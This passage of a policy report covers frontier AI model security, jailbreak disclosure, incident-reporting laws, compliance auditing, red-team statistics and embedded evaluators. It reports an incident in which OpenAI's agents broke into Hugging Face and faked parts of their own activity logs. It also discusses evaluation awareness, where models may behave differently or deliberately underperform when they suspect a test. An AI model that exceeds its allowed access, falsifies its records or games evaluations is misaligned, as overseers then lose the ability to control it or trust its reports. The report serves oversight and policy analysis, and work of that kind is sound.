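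RAND does not give the cost of each level, but it says that cost and effort rise steeply. Much of SL1 and SL2 is good practice that many companies already follow. SL4 reduces productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. At SL5, researchers could not install new software without testing and signing it first, and a company might have to give up training across several sites. These burdens also fall on the people who build safeguards, so they could delay safety research.

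Security up to SL3 probably provides most of the benefit against mass-casualty misuse. A state with a weapons programme already employs experts, so it would gain less from a stolen model than a small group would. A small group is unlikely to defeat SL3 on its own, and would more probably get the weights from a criminal, a careless partner or a disgruntled employee. The case for SL4 and SL5 depends more on military competition and on models that can do AI research.

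That division is not complete, because states can lose control of what they steal or build. In 2017, a group published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A model stolen by an intelligence agency could reach the public in the same way.

Timing is also a problem because secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, while a developer may learn that a model is dangerous only a few weeks before release. The task force proposes preparing in advance, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A law could similarly require SL3 for any model that crosses a weapons threshold, along with a credible plan for reaching higher levels. This would cost far less than requiring SL5 for every model, and developers would not have to start construction after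 discovering the danger.

### If an open-weight model catches up

In late 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Critics of weight security can argue that if an equally dangerous model will soon be free to download, securing a closed model's weights protects the public for only a few months. This is largely right for any single model, and it is a good reason not to pay for SL5 merely to keep amateurs from getting help with weapons.

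But developers keep releasing better models. If open models stay nine months behind, securing weights always keeps the latest nine months of progress from attackers. Those months can help if somebody uses them to improve DNA-order screening or prepare vaccines. Theft could also shorten the gap, since whoever receives a stolen model can publish it or learn from it. And an open-weight developer may have filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, so its model could be much less dangerous than a closed model that it matches on general tests.

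The Code partly accepts the objection by exempting a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This saves developers from guarding a model that thieves have no reason to steal, but the comparison is too broad. Suppose the open model is better overall but was trained without virology, while the closed one is strong in that subject. Under a general comparison, the developer could stop protecting the more dangerous model. The exemption would work better if it compared the two on each dangerous capability.

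The exemption also removes the Code's protections against tampering, to which the objection doesn't apply. Millions of people may still use a hosted model after a better open one appears, and a backdoor in the hosted model would harm them just as much. The AI Act's general duty of adequate cybersecurity still applies, but without the Code's list of measures. An amended exemption could drop the rules on secrecy and keep those on integrity.

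## Finding, reporting and fixing flaws after release

Other people will find flaws in a model's safeguards after release, however carefully the developer tested it. Software makers have an established process for this, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the maker, who reproduces the problem, rates its severity, writes a patch and then publishes a notice so that customers know to install it. Researchers usually keep the flaw secret until the patch is ready or a deadline passes. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, normally gives makers 90 days. Without a deadline, a maker could leave a flaw unpatched for as long as it stayed secret.

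The severity rating usually comes from CVSS, a public scoring system that runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and what damage would follow. The Log4j flaw of 2021 scored 10 because an attacker anywhere on the internet could take over a server by sending it a line of text. A bank with 300 unpatched flaws can use the scores to decide which to fix first.

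### A jailbreak in the same process

If a biologist finds a way of phrasing requests that gets a hosted model to give detailed help with a biological weapon, she can report it privately, as she would a software flaw. Unlike most software makers, the developer can then search its own records for other users who tried the same thing, as far as its privacy rules and stored data allow.

Reproducing the problem is harder, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If the method works one time in ten, a developer that tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time. The developer would need 22 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it work at least once. Someone also has to judge whether the answer is correct and useful, and few people have the expertise to do that for weapons.

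Rating severity is the hardest step in the process. CVSS rates damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. On a strict reading, a jailbreak that leaks no private data, changes no files and leaves the service running would score 0, even if the answers could help someone kill thousands of people. A useful scale for jailbreaks would have to measure how many dangerous questions the method unlocks, how much the answers add to what the attacker could find elsewhere, how much skill the method takes, and whether it works on other companies' models. A jailbreak can be severe on one of these factors and mild on another. One method might unlock a single question for anyone who copies it, while another unlocks every question but takes an expert a week to apply. GovAI published a report in June 2026 on moving towards a common standard for evaluating safeguards against biological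 misuse, but no jailbreak scale is yet as widely accepted as CVSS.

A developer can often repair a hosted model within hours by adjusting a classifier. But if the classifier learns to block one way of disguising a harmful request, attackers can look for a similar one, and a broader block stops more legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, American models' safeguards blocked its requests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, so it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A developer should therefore rerun earlier jailbreaks and a set of harmless expert questions after each repair. Even then, the developer has not removed the root cause of the flaw, which NIST asks software makers to do.

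Customers have nothing to install after a public notice, and a jailbreak method that no longer works on one model may still work on a competitor's or on an open-weight model. For a CBRN jailbreak, a developer could withhold the method and publish when it learned of the flaw, how serious it was, how long the repair took and whether anyone had misused it.

Other developers need to know the method used to exploit a flaw so that they can test their own models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, whose parties include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and CBRN threats. However, the institute found that details of how companies implement and use the agreement were unclear. Because the agreement is among the largest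 companies, it also leaves out smaller developers and most of those that publish open weights.

### Rewards and legal protection for outside researchers

Some developers pay people to attack their safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who got answers to all eight questions in its public trial. That May, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its newer CBRN classifiers before deploying them. In July, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions with a single method. OpenAI vetted the participants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy makes sense for this subject, but it means outsiders learn only the results that the company chooses to publish.

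A fixed reward becomes less attractive as safeguards improve. The UK AI Security Institute needed about seven hours to break one well-protected model, so a $25,000 reward would have paid its experts more than $3,500 an hour. If Anthropic's testers had fully broken its latest classifiers at the end of their 1,736 hours, the same reward would have paid about $14 an hour. A programme that receives no reports may therefore have strong safeguards or too small a reward. To tell which, a regulator would need to know how many hours people spent trying to break the safeguards.

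Researchers outside these programmes run legal risks. In the United States, the main law against hacking punishes unauthorised access to computers, and most developers' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under that law, but this policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies.

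Such a promise is not enough for CBRN research, because a company cannot waive criminal law. In Britain, for example, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse, and a researcher who saves a jailbroken model's answers might have to argue that she had one. Using harmless stand-in questions reduces this risk. When the research requires the real question, the researcher needs an arrangement with a government body as well as with the developer.

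Under two proposals from 2025, a body outside the AI companies would receive reports of flaws or incidents. Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes covering a wide range of flaws, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer affected. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a larger role for government, modelled on US rules for aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biological research. Developers would define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The agency would then help change the developers' safety procedures. The centre seems better suited to jailbreaks, which researchers find often, and the agency to rarer events such as actual misuse or stolen weights.

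### What triggers a report, and how soon

Reporting a flaw to its maker is different from the maker's duty to report it to the government. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, note that companies had mostly disclosed vulnerabilities through voluntary information-sharing until the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The table compares these duties with those in the frontier AI laws.

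| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are already using, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours and fuller notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
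| EU AI Act and its Code | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious security breach | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
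| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois act (from 2027) | The same | 72 hours from having good reason to believe that one has occurred | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* also lists a general 15-day limit under Article 73 of the AI Act, but that article covers high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, not general-purpose models as such.

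The reporting triggers differ more than the deadlines. A software maker must report a flaw once it learns that attackers are using it, even without evidence of injury. According to TechTarget, routine bugs and flaws patched before anyone exploits them don't have to be reported, which keeps the number of reports down. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the reporting period can begin with a customer complaint or a news story, so the maker cannot avoid the duty by ignoring them. The duty continues after the maker stops supporting the product.

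The American AI laws mostly require developers to report incidents only after they cause harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three states define a critical safety incident identically and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Misuse by a customer counts only once it has caused catastrophic harm, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

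On a literal reading, none of the three states requires a report in any of these cases:

- An outside researcher shows that a universal jailbreak gets reliable help with a chemical weapon.
- A user gets that help, and the developer notices before the user has made anything.
- An attacker uses that help to kill ten people.

The 24-hour rule doesn't cover the second case, because it applies only to what is already a critical safety incident. The developer would probably call the police, but these laws don't require it to. In the third case, the EU's Code would require a report within ten days if the model's help led to the deaths. The Code sets no incident deadline for a jailbreak that has harmed nobody, though the developer may have to redo its risk assessment if the flaw undermines its reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

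The Cyber Resilience Act offers a better trigger for reporting CBRN misuse, even though its rules probably don't cover a jailbreak that doesn't harm devices or data. An AI version would require developers to notify the government soon after learning that someone has used a jailbreak to get serious help with a CBRN weapon. Developers could still fix most jailbreaks without telling the government, and the government would learn of the rest while the police still had time to act.

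### Early experience with reports

California's reporting law had its first major test in the summer of 2026. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public knew about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed it themselves. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter bill but has since asked the state for a tougher law.

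The dispute centered on the category for deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and doubted that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation published in late August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether the catastrophic risk was materially higher. Officials had given their answer before this finding was public, and the investigators had access only because OpenAI allowed it. Under the agreement, they examined 18 days of activity and did not assess how well the company had responded. A reporting duty can't reveal such facts if the developer must establish them before it knows whether the duty applies.

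Nobody outside the state government yet knows how many reports California has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If developers have filed nothing, they may have had no qualifying incidents or failed to report them. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without company names, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

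The California form also covers only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official can learn from this that something went wrong, but not whether the danger is over. By contrast, a software maker under the European law adds detail in stages as it learns more, and the EU's Code calls for updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident.

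In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues say that how officials sort incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also say the state will need to ensure that it gets enough information on serious incidents. Sorting requires judgment because the Cal OES portal for the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the rest. If it sorts strictly by the legal definition of an incident, a researcher's well-documented CBRN jailbreak would get the lowest priority because nobody has been hurt. It would do better to ask whether people can still use the flaw, how much the flaw would help an attacker, and whether other developers' models share it.

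Widening the definition of a reportable incident would bring in more useful reports, but a wider definition is difficult to draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the United States still has no settled definition under a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking developers to report a wider range of events but keeping most reports brief. A developer could send a simple notice while it deals with the problem and give details afterwards. Their list would include unexpected findings, signs of advanced capability in biology or cyberattack, and failures of safety or security, and the state could adjust it by regulation.

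Reports of unfixed flaws also create a new target for attackers. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) warns that the European reporting platform will hold a constantly updated register of the most dangerous unfixed flaws in products across the continent. Authorities can delay passing on a report when sharing it would be too risky. A register of working CBRN jailbreaks would be at least as attractive to thieves, so a first report should describe what the jailbreak achieves but omit the prompts, which the developer should keep until an official needs them.

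### Correcting a hosted model

For a hosted model, a duty to correct can mean updating the safeguards, restricting what the model does, or withdrawing it. A narrow flaw may need only a classifier update. If the developer can't close the flaw quickly, it can send questions on the affected subject to an older model or accept them only from vetted users. Withdrawal is the last resort, but it is practical. In April 2025, OpenAI began to roll back an update to its GPT-4o model three days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

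Businesses that have built a model into their products bear much of the cost when it is withdrawn. A developer can reduce that cost by keeping an earlier, safer version ready, and it will probably withdraw a flawed model sooner if doing so is less expensive. Any fix or withdrawal also has to cover the copies licensed to cloud companies, so the developer's contracts should let it push an urgent fix to those copies or stop the service. Because users keep the answers they already have, a duty to correct a CBRN flaw should include searching for accounts that exploited it.

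Developers can respond quickly to a problem only if they notice it. OpenAI concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the company later paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code notes that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before a developer knows it has a problem, so developers should keep track of it beforehand. It also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to delay.

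The European Commission can already order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but no American state can. In November 2026, an expert-advised report for California's governor recommended that developers maintain verified procedures for shutting their models down and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such an order would be most useful against a developer that refuses to act on a known flaw. It would be a drastic response to an ordinary jailbreak, for which an order to restrict the model on one subject would usually be enough.

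### Open weights and the decision to release

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can warn users, offer a better version, and ask websites and cloud companies to remove the old one. Removal helps somewhat, because many people use open-weight models through a hosting service and would lose easy access. But it does not affect anyone who already has a copy. Meta sent takedown requests after its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, and copies kept circulating. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled.

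Reporting also gets harder, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies of the model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul said when she signed New York's law that she and the legislature had agreed that a report on a model modified by an unrelated party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. That is fair to the developer, but the state may learn little from the report beyond what was already in the news.

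A new jailbreak matters much less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because users can already train an open-weight model to stop refusing. It would be more serious to discover a dangerous capability that the developer's tests had missed, or one that the developer had filtered out but further training restores. The developer can't remove that capability from existing copies, so it has to decide whether to release the model based on tests of a version that has been retrained and no longer refuses.

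Hosting a model before publishing its weights can help if the developer uses that time to look for dangerous capabilities. Suppose outside biologists, with permission to retrain the model, find in the fourth month that it can do something dangerous. The developer can then filter the training data further, train again and publish the safer version. If it had published the weights on the first day, the dangerous version would already be on thousands of computers. But a six-month delay could use up much of a model's commercial life, so a developer has little reason to wait if its model is far below any CBRN threshold. It has more reason to wait if the model is close to a threshold, because it can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights.

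## Checking compliance and penalising failure

A duty to fix jailbreaks or secure model weights has little force unless someone outside the company can check compliance. How hard that is depends partly on how a legislature writes the requirement. It can prescribe a control, such as a classifier that screens every answer, or a result, such as a safeguard that outside experts cannot break in 200 hours. Or it can scale the required protection to the risk, so that a developer must do more if its model could help a novice make a weapon.

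A prescribed control is the easiest to check because the examiner only has to confirm that it is in place and switched on. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues, who compared American security regimes for RAND, that the detailed rules for classified information were easier to understand and follow. But a cybersecurity expert told them that companies under such rules often assume they are secure once they have completed the checklist.

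A rule that prescribes only a result lets the company choose the design. In RAND's example, requiring a fence around dangerous chemicals makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling access to the building would work better. But when the company chooses the design, the examiner has to judge whether an unfamiliar one achieves the result. For an AI safeguard, the examiner has to attack it or check how well somebody else attacked it.

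Rules that scale protection to risk are the hardest to examine, because the examiner has to judge the company's risk assessment before looking at any safeguards. A company that finds a low risk needs little protection, so it has a reason to rate its risk as low. Small health-care providers told auditors that they struggled even to complete such assessments. Frontier developers have the experts to complete them, but the examiner may lack the experts to judge them.

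Most of the regimes RAND studied mix these approaches. Under the rules for American chemical plants, the quantity of hazardous material on site determined whether a plant was covered. Covered plants had to meet 18 performance standards through a security plan that officials reviewed. An AI law that combined a capability threshold, a few named controls and a tested result would be a similar mix.

### What went wrong in other industries

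RAND's report is the main comparative evidence on how to enforce security rules against AI developers. Mitch and colleagues say they examined seven American regimes, although one of their tables lists eight and a later one omits FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. They also reviewed the literature and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few interviewees were working at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

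Little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies actually are, so Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime produces the best security. Their evidence is mostly about whether companies followed the rules. They conclude that a working regime needs four elements:

- an overseeing body with enough authority, staff and expertise
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify compliance
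- penalties or other consequences for failure.

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The electricity industry then set up a body, now called NERC, to write reliability standards. The standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. NERC itself lobbied for the power to penalise companies, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

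FedRAMP had authority but could not keep up with applications. Some agencies got tired of waiting and used cloud services it had not approved. A backlog could do more damage in AI, where a leading developer may release several models in six months. If approval took six months, a developer would either sell outdated models or press for exemptions.

Staff shortages were worse in health care. The privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, to 60 at one point, while complaints and reported breaches rose substantially. If 60 investigators had each inspected one organisation a week for 48 weeks a year, visiting them all would have taken almost 350 years. Frontier AI would be much easier to cover because it has far fewer developers. Sixty examiners would be enough to assign five to each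 of twelve developers, if the government could find 60 people with the right skills.

The payment-card industry used automated scanners to look for weaknesses in companies' networks. Independent researchers found that some scanners did not reliably detect known flaws, and that companies with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. An AI examiner who tested every model with the same list of old jailbreaks could also pass models with serious weaknesses, since developers would train their models to refuse those particular prompts.

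A 2020 review found that the government had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for its chemical-plant rules in more than ten years, and that some companies no longer considered it relevant. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce the rules. An AI standard would become outdated much sooner if nobody revised it.

Regulators in these industries seldom punished anyone. They usually gave a company a deadline and a plan for correcting its failures, and kept fines for serious, repeated or wilful violations. They could also withdraw something the company needed, such as a nuclear operating licence or access to federal contracts, or publish its failures. The US health department lists every breach that affects more than 500 people on a website known as the "wall of shame". A correction plan suits a missing log or an overdue test, but if a model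 is already giving users serious help with a weapon, the regulator needs the power to restrict the model while the developer repairs it.

### The compliance file

The Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to keep a technical file showing how their product meets the law. An AI developer could keep a similar file for each model, and the leading companies already write much of what would go into it. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared company policies and found that OpenAI prepared two internal reports, both reviewed by an internal group. One gave the results of capability tests, and the other listed the routes to severe harm that the company had identified, the safeguards on each route, how well they worked, and the remaining risk. The institute found no published safety framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

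For weapons misuse, a useful file would contain at least:

- the threat model and capability thresholds, with the resources the developer compared the model against
- the capability tests, including which version the testers used and how hard they tried to get its best performance
- each safeguard's miss rate and false-alarm rate, with the hours that experts spent attacking it
- the attackers that weight security is meant to stop, and a record of who has access
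- every later change to the model or its safeguards, along with incidents and repairs
- the name of the person who approved release, and any objections from staff.

Staff need legal protection for their written objections, because few people would normally record them if they expected a regulator to read them. This protection is worth the trouble because an examiner who reads only the argument that prevailed inside the company cannot easily find what the company missed.

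Vague commitments make a file hard to check. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks and found a median score of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would score 54%, so better frameworks are already feasible. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning they have no documented process for staff outside the project to check its work.

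Cotra (2026) takes this objection further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies because they do not yet make structured, standard safety claims that anyone could verify. She is writing about loss of control, which has no settled method of measurement. Her objection is weaker for misuse. A claim that experts found no universal jailbreak in 500 hours of work is specific enough to check, although how much safety it establishes is a separate question.

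### Five kinds of proof

An examiner can accept several kinds of evidence that the file is true and the safeguards work.

| Proof | What the examiner gets | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | A named executive who is answerable for a false statement | No outsider has checked |
| Audit | An outsider's finding on whether the company did what it promised | A company with weak promises can pass |
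| Safety case | The whole argument that the model is safe enough, with evidence | The company writes it to persuade |
| Adversarial testing | Direct evidence of how safeguards perform under attack | It covers only the attacks that testers tried |
| Resident evaluators | A view of training, internal use and decisions over months | The company usually controls access |

RAND's cases suggest that attestation works poorly on its own. The US Defense Department at first let contractors attest that they followed its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found contractors that lacked multi-factor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment, then began auditing a sample of organisations and found widespread non-compliance. Attestation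 still helps to establish who is responsible, but an AI law should not rely on it for models that could contribute to mass deaths.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For weapons misuse, a developer could argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that it has the ability but safeguards prevent anyone from using it. To make the second argument, the developer might need to show that its classifiers stop nearly all attacks, that account monitoring finds persistent attackers, that nobody can steal the weights, and that vetted users are honest. If the argument needs all four claims, and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the argument has about a 66% chance of being sound.

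Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. A safety case makes a company explain why it believes a system is safe, which a checklist does not. But preparing one can become a paperwork exercise. After a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They missed the fire hazard that probably caused the explosion. A regulator that accepts safety cases therefore needs staff who can look for flaws in the argument.

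### What a test with no successful attack proves

Even if testers make 300 attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail, the true success rate could be above zero. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A higher success rate would make that result less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

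If all n attempts fail, the bound p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

A bound of 1% would still allow about 100 successes if 1,000 people each made ten attempts. To lower the bound to one expected success in those 10,000 attempts, testers would need 30,000 failures in a row.

The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that the attempts are independent and that real attackers resemble the testers. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to a single attempt than to 300 independent ones. Real attackers learn from each refusal, choose the most promising method and share what works. When somebody finds a universal jailbreak, the success rate for anyone who has it can jump from near zero to near 100%.

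Anthropic's classifier tests show that a success rate per attempt can be misleading. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final version and found one serious breach. With one success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4.7 divided by the number of attempts, or one in 42,000. But the person who found the breach could have kept using it until the developer stopped them.

Counting teams instead of prompts gives a less misleading figure. If 20 separate expert teams each spent 100 hours on a safeguard and none broke it, the bound would be about 3/20, so even after 2,000 hours of skilled work, up to 15% of similar teams might succeed. Getting the bound down to 1% would take 300 teams, and that many skilled teams may not exist. A legal test based on hours of expert effort can still expose weak safeguards and compare models, but a regulator should not treat a pass as proof that a successful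 attack is very unlikely.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead because a model behaves differently when it suspects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. The best model's accuracy was equivalent to picking the test out of a pair 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are much quicker to raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

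The institute's figure alone does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score just as high. Test results become misleading when a model can tell the difference and changes its behaviour accordingly. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never gives harmful help in those, but gives it in 10% of the conversations it believes are real. Testers would see harmful help in only 2% of tests, a fifth of the true rate.

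If a model can recognise tests, some evidence about weapons misuse becomes less reliable. A high score on a virology test remains informative because a model cannot fake knowledge it does not have, but a low score is less reliable because the model might deliberately do badly. Tests of refusal training are open to the same doubt, because the model that decides whether to refuse may also recognise the test. Tests of a separate classifier are probably less affected, because it is a simpler system that only scores text, and it receives much the same text from a tester as from an attacker.

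Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations, though this raises privacy problems. They can also study the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Both methods need access that outside testers rarely get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why testing only the finished model is inadequate. The others are that some serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo was working towards becoming a resident evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during development, so no test of a finished model could have prevented it.

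### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the arrangement to governments placing supervisors in banks. Both companies also made pledges about outside evaluation under a White House accord.

METR was the first evaluator to get this access at Anthropic. Six of its staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove sensitive information.

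METR published its first two reports under this arrangement on 5 November. For the main one, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider working only from published documents could hardly have challenged the company's judgement on this.

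METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to say when redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

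A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the committee's chair accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercial secrets but asks for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). That is a reasonable compromise, and it would matter even more for biology, where an evaluator's best evidence might be dangerous to publish as well as commercially sensitive. A regulator with the right to read the full report could check the evidence without making the sensitive parts public.

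METR's two reports are about AI that speeds up AI research, not about weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and mentions early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each a separate task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls placed on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning,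 a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The first assessments concern models during training and internal use, so none will establish whether a customer could get help with a biological weapon.

Critics say this falls well short of an employee's access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

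The rule on what employees say is the most restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what it learns in these discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a safety test, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would need other proof to publish the claim. It could still report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but he agrees that they do not fulfil the September promise.

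A deeper objection concerns independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The second point is stronger. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, but unlike a bank supervisor, it cannot stay if the company wants it to leave.

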